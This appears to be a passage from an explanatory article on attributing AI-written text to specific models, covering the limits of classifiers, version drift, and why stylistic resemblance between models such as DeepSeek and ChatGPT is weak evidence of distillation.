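Here p(text | k) is how likely candidate k is to write such a text, and π_k is how likely k is to be the source before we look at the text. Suppose the only candidates are ChatGPT and Claude, with equal π_k. ChatGPT would produce a text with these features once in 10,000 answers, and Claude would do so once in 100,000. Neither is a good match, but the formula gives a 91% probability that ChatGPT is the source.

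Sun and colleagues trained classifiers with one model left off the list of candidates, then tested them on that model's answers. When Grok was left out, the classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's texts to ChatGPT. A user who saw only the labels could not have told that the list was incomplete.

A classifier can be allowed to reject every candidate. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ATLAS, which trains a lightly adapted copy of an open model to predict text from each candidate family. It rejects a text if none of the adapted copies predicts it better than the original model does. With GPT, Claude and Gemini as the candidates, ATLAS rejected 68.2% of texts from Falcon3 7B and 74.6% from Granite 3.0 8B, two models with no reported link to those families. This is a clear improvement on a forced choice, but ATLAS still attributed between a quarter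 and a third of each model's texts to one of the three families.

### New versions and long conversations

Ko and colleagues also tested attribution across model versions. They trained on the oldest of four versions from each of five families, and then asked which family had written texts by the later three. Guessing would be right 20% of the time:

| Test texts | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
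|---|---|---|
| Familiar versions and subjects | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New subjects and a new style of prompt | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| New versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Both | 65.3% | 74.3% |

New model versions make texts much harder to trace than new subjects do, as one would expect if each round of post-training changes a model's verbal tics. ATLAS is less affected, partly because it limits how much any single token can count. In the simplest case, if one copy gives a token a probability of 20% and another gives it 10%, the first scores 1 and the second 0.5. The method then averages these scores over the text, so one unexpected word can't decide the result.

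Retraining also helps. Fu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95% on newly released models, but only after adding a small number of labelled samples from those models to the training data.

A model's style also depends on the preceding text in the conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that when a model continues a conversation started by another model, it picks up some of that model's style, which makes classifiers less reliable. Long conversations also change a model's answers when no other model is involved. For each of the nine models, a standard statistical test compared its answers in long conversations with its answers in fresh ones, and at least 55% of the time wrongly concluded that they came from different models.

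Asking the model what it is doesn't solve the problem. In Tian's experiments, DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations.

### Whether resemblance shows copying

DeepSeek's answer may seem to show that its developer trained it on ChatGPT's output. Training on another model's answers does transfer style. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base models from Meta and Google on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on six distilled models whose teachers were publicly known, and it identified the right teacher from three candidates every time. A student can therefore be easy to distinguish from its teacher and still resemble it more than it resembles other developers' models.

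People used this kind of evidence in early 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had improperly obtained OpenAI data to train its models. Copyleaks (2025), which sells plagiarism and AI detection, announced that 74.2% of texts by DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's style, "indicating a possible reliance" on OpenAI's model in training. According to Windows Central's *Is DeepSeek AI a brand new secondhand ChatGPT*, the company's classifiers had to agree unanimously, to reduce false positives.

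That safeguard helps against the errors of a single classifier but not against a gap that all of them share. Tech.co's *Study: DeepSeek Could Be Training on OpenAI’s Output* reports that the classifiers were trained on text from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. They could therefore only attribute a text in a style common to many other assistants to one of those four or to none.

Copyleaks' result for another model is also hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' findings. *Did DeepSeek-R1 Train on OpenAI's Model?* (Aimuengheuwa, 2025) reports that Copyleaks found 99.3% "independence" for Microsoft's Phi-4. Sun and colleagues' classifier assigned most of Phi-4's texts to ChatGPT or DeepSeek, and they note that Phi-4 was trained on a substantial amount of synthetic data. The two methods can give opposite impressions of the same model because Sun and colleagues' classifier had to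 assign every text to a model, while Copyleaks' classifiers could disagree and leave a text unassigned.

Three months later, DeepSeek was suspected of training on text from Google's models instead. *Using slop forensics to determine model ancestry* (2025) describes how Sam Paech, one of the researchers behind *Antislop*, built a profile of each model's overused words and ran the profiles through software that biologists use to infer family trees. The results suggested that DeepSeek had switched from OpenAI's models to Gemini as a source of training text. Wiggers (2025), in the TechCrunch article *DeepSeek may have used Google’s Gemini to train its latest model*, called the similarity in wording "not a smoking gun". DeepSeek had not disclosed its training data, so outsiders could not check. A family tree also represents the process poorly, because a model can learn from several others at once.

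There are several ways for two models to resemble each other without one developer copying from the other:

- **Shared training text.** Collections of web text have signatures too. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that a classifier could tell five of them apart 60.7% of the time, with chance at 20%. Two developers who use the same collection may pass on the same habits. If it contains ChatGPT's output, a new model can pick up ChatGPT's style, and even its name, from the open web.
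- **A common assistant style.** *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) tested a detector that works from 100 sample texts. On posts by Qwen3 8B it scored 0.87 with samples from that model and 0.82 with samples from Mistral-Nemo, a model from a different company, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that modern post-trained models largely share their stylistic fingerprints.
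- **Similar choices in post-training.** Graders at different companies may reward the same things.

A resemblance between two models' texts also doesn't show which model learned from the other. When ChatGPT was left off the list of possible sources, Sun and colleagues' classifier assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's texts to Phi-4. The version they tested, GPT-4o, came out months before Phi-4, so it can't have learned from Phi-4.

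The weight of the evidence depends on how often models resemble each other for these other reasons:

odds of copying afterwards = odds beforehand × P(resemblance | copied) / P(resemblance | not copied)

Suppose 90% of models trained on ChatGPT's answers resemble ChatGPT more than any other candidate, but so do 60% of other models. Finding that resemblance then multiplies by only 1.5 the odds that a model was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which raises a 50% probability to 60%. The 60% rate for other models is invented but not far-fetched. When Sun and colleagues left Claude, Grok and Gemini off the list of candidates, most text from each was attributed to ChatGPT.

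The same caution applies to more recent results. Ko and colleagues found that 85% to 94% of texts from Kimi-K2.6, GLM 5.2 and MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo, all from Chinese companies, most resembled Claude, while 90.6% of texts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro most resembled GPT. The rule that rejected most texts from Falcon and Granite rejected at most 0.4% of texts from these models. This evidence is stronger than Copyleaks' because the researchers had tested their method on models with known teachers and allowed it to return "none". But Falcon and Granite are older and smaller than these models, and two unrelated models are too few to show how often a recent assistant would match Claude or GPT by coincidence. Ko and colleagues don't assume that any of these companies used distillation.

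### What a sound attribution would need

Attribution is most reliable when it tests only whether one particular model wrote a reply. In Tian's test, an examiner sends the same conversation to that model several times, then ranks the disputed reply among the new answers by how typical of the model each one looks. If the model did write the disputed reply, and the settings are the same, the reply is equally likely to take any rank.

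When a genuine reply is ranked against four new answers, it has a one in five chance of coming last. The chance of this happening at four separate points in a conversation is (1/5)⁴, or one in 625. The false positive rate therefore follows from the design, as it does with a watermark, and doesn't depend on a theory of the model's style. In tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the method wrongly rejected 5.6% of genuine conversations and caught 81% of those in which another model had taken over. A customer could use it to check that a reseller is supplying the right model, but a teacher couldn't use it on an anonymous essay because it requires the original prompt.

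When only the text is available, an examiner would need samples from current versions of every plausible model, written for the same kind of task, and a classifier that can return no answer. The examiner should measure the classifier's error rates on models and rewriting methods that were not in its training data. Several long texts from the same source are much better evidence than one short one, but even then, naming a model family is safer than naming a version. The result also depends on how likely each model was to be the source before the text was examined, just as the reliability of a detector's flag depends on the share of essays that are machine-written.

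A claim of copying also needs a comparison group of recent models whose developers can document that they did not train on the suspected teacher's output. If those models resemble the teacher just as closely, the resemblance is weak evidence of copying. Direct evidence would be better, such as account records showing that a developer collected the teacher's answers in bulk, or training files that contain them. OpenAI may have had such records in the DeepSeek case, but *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft*, a commentary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, notes that OpenAI had not disclosed its evidence.
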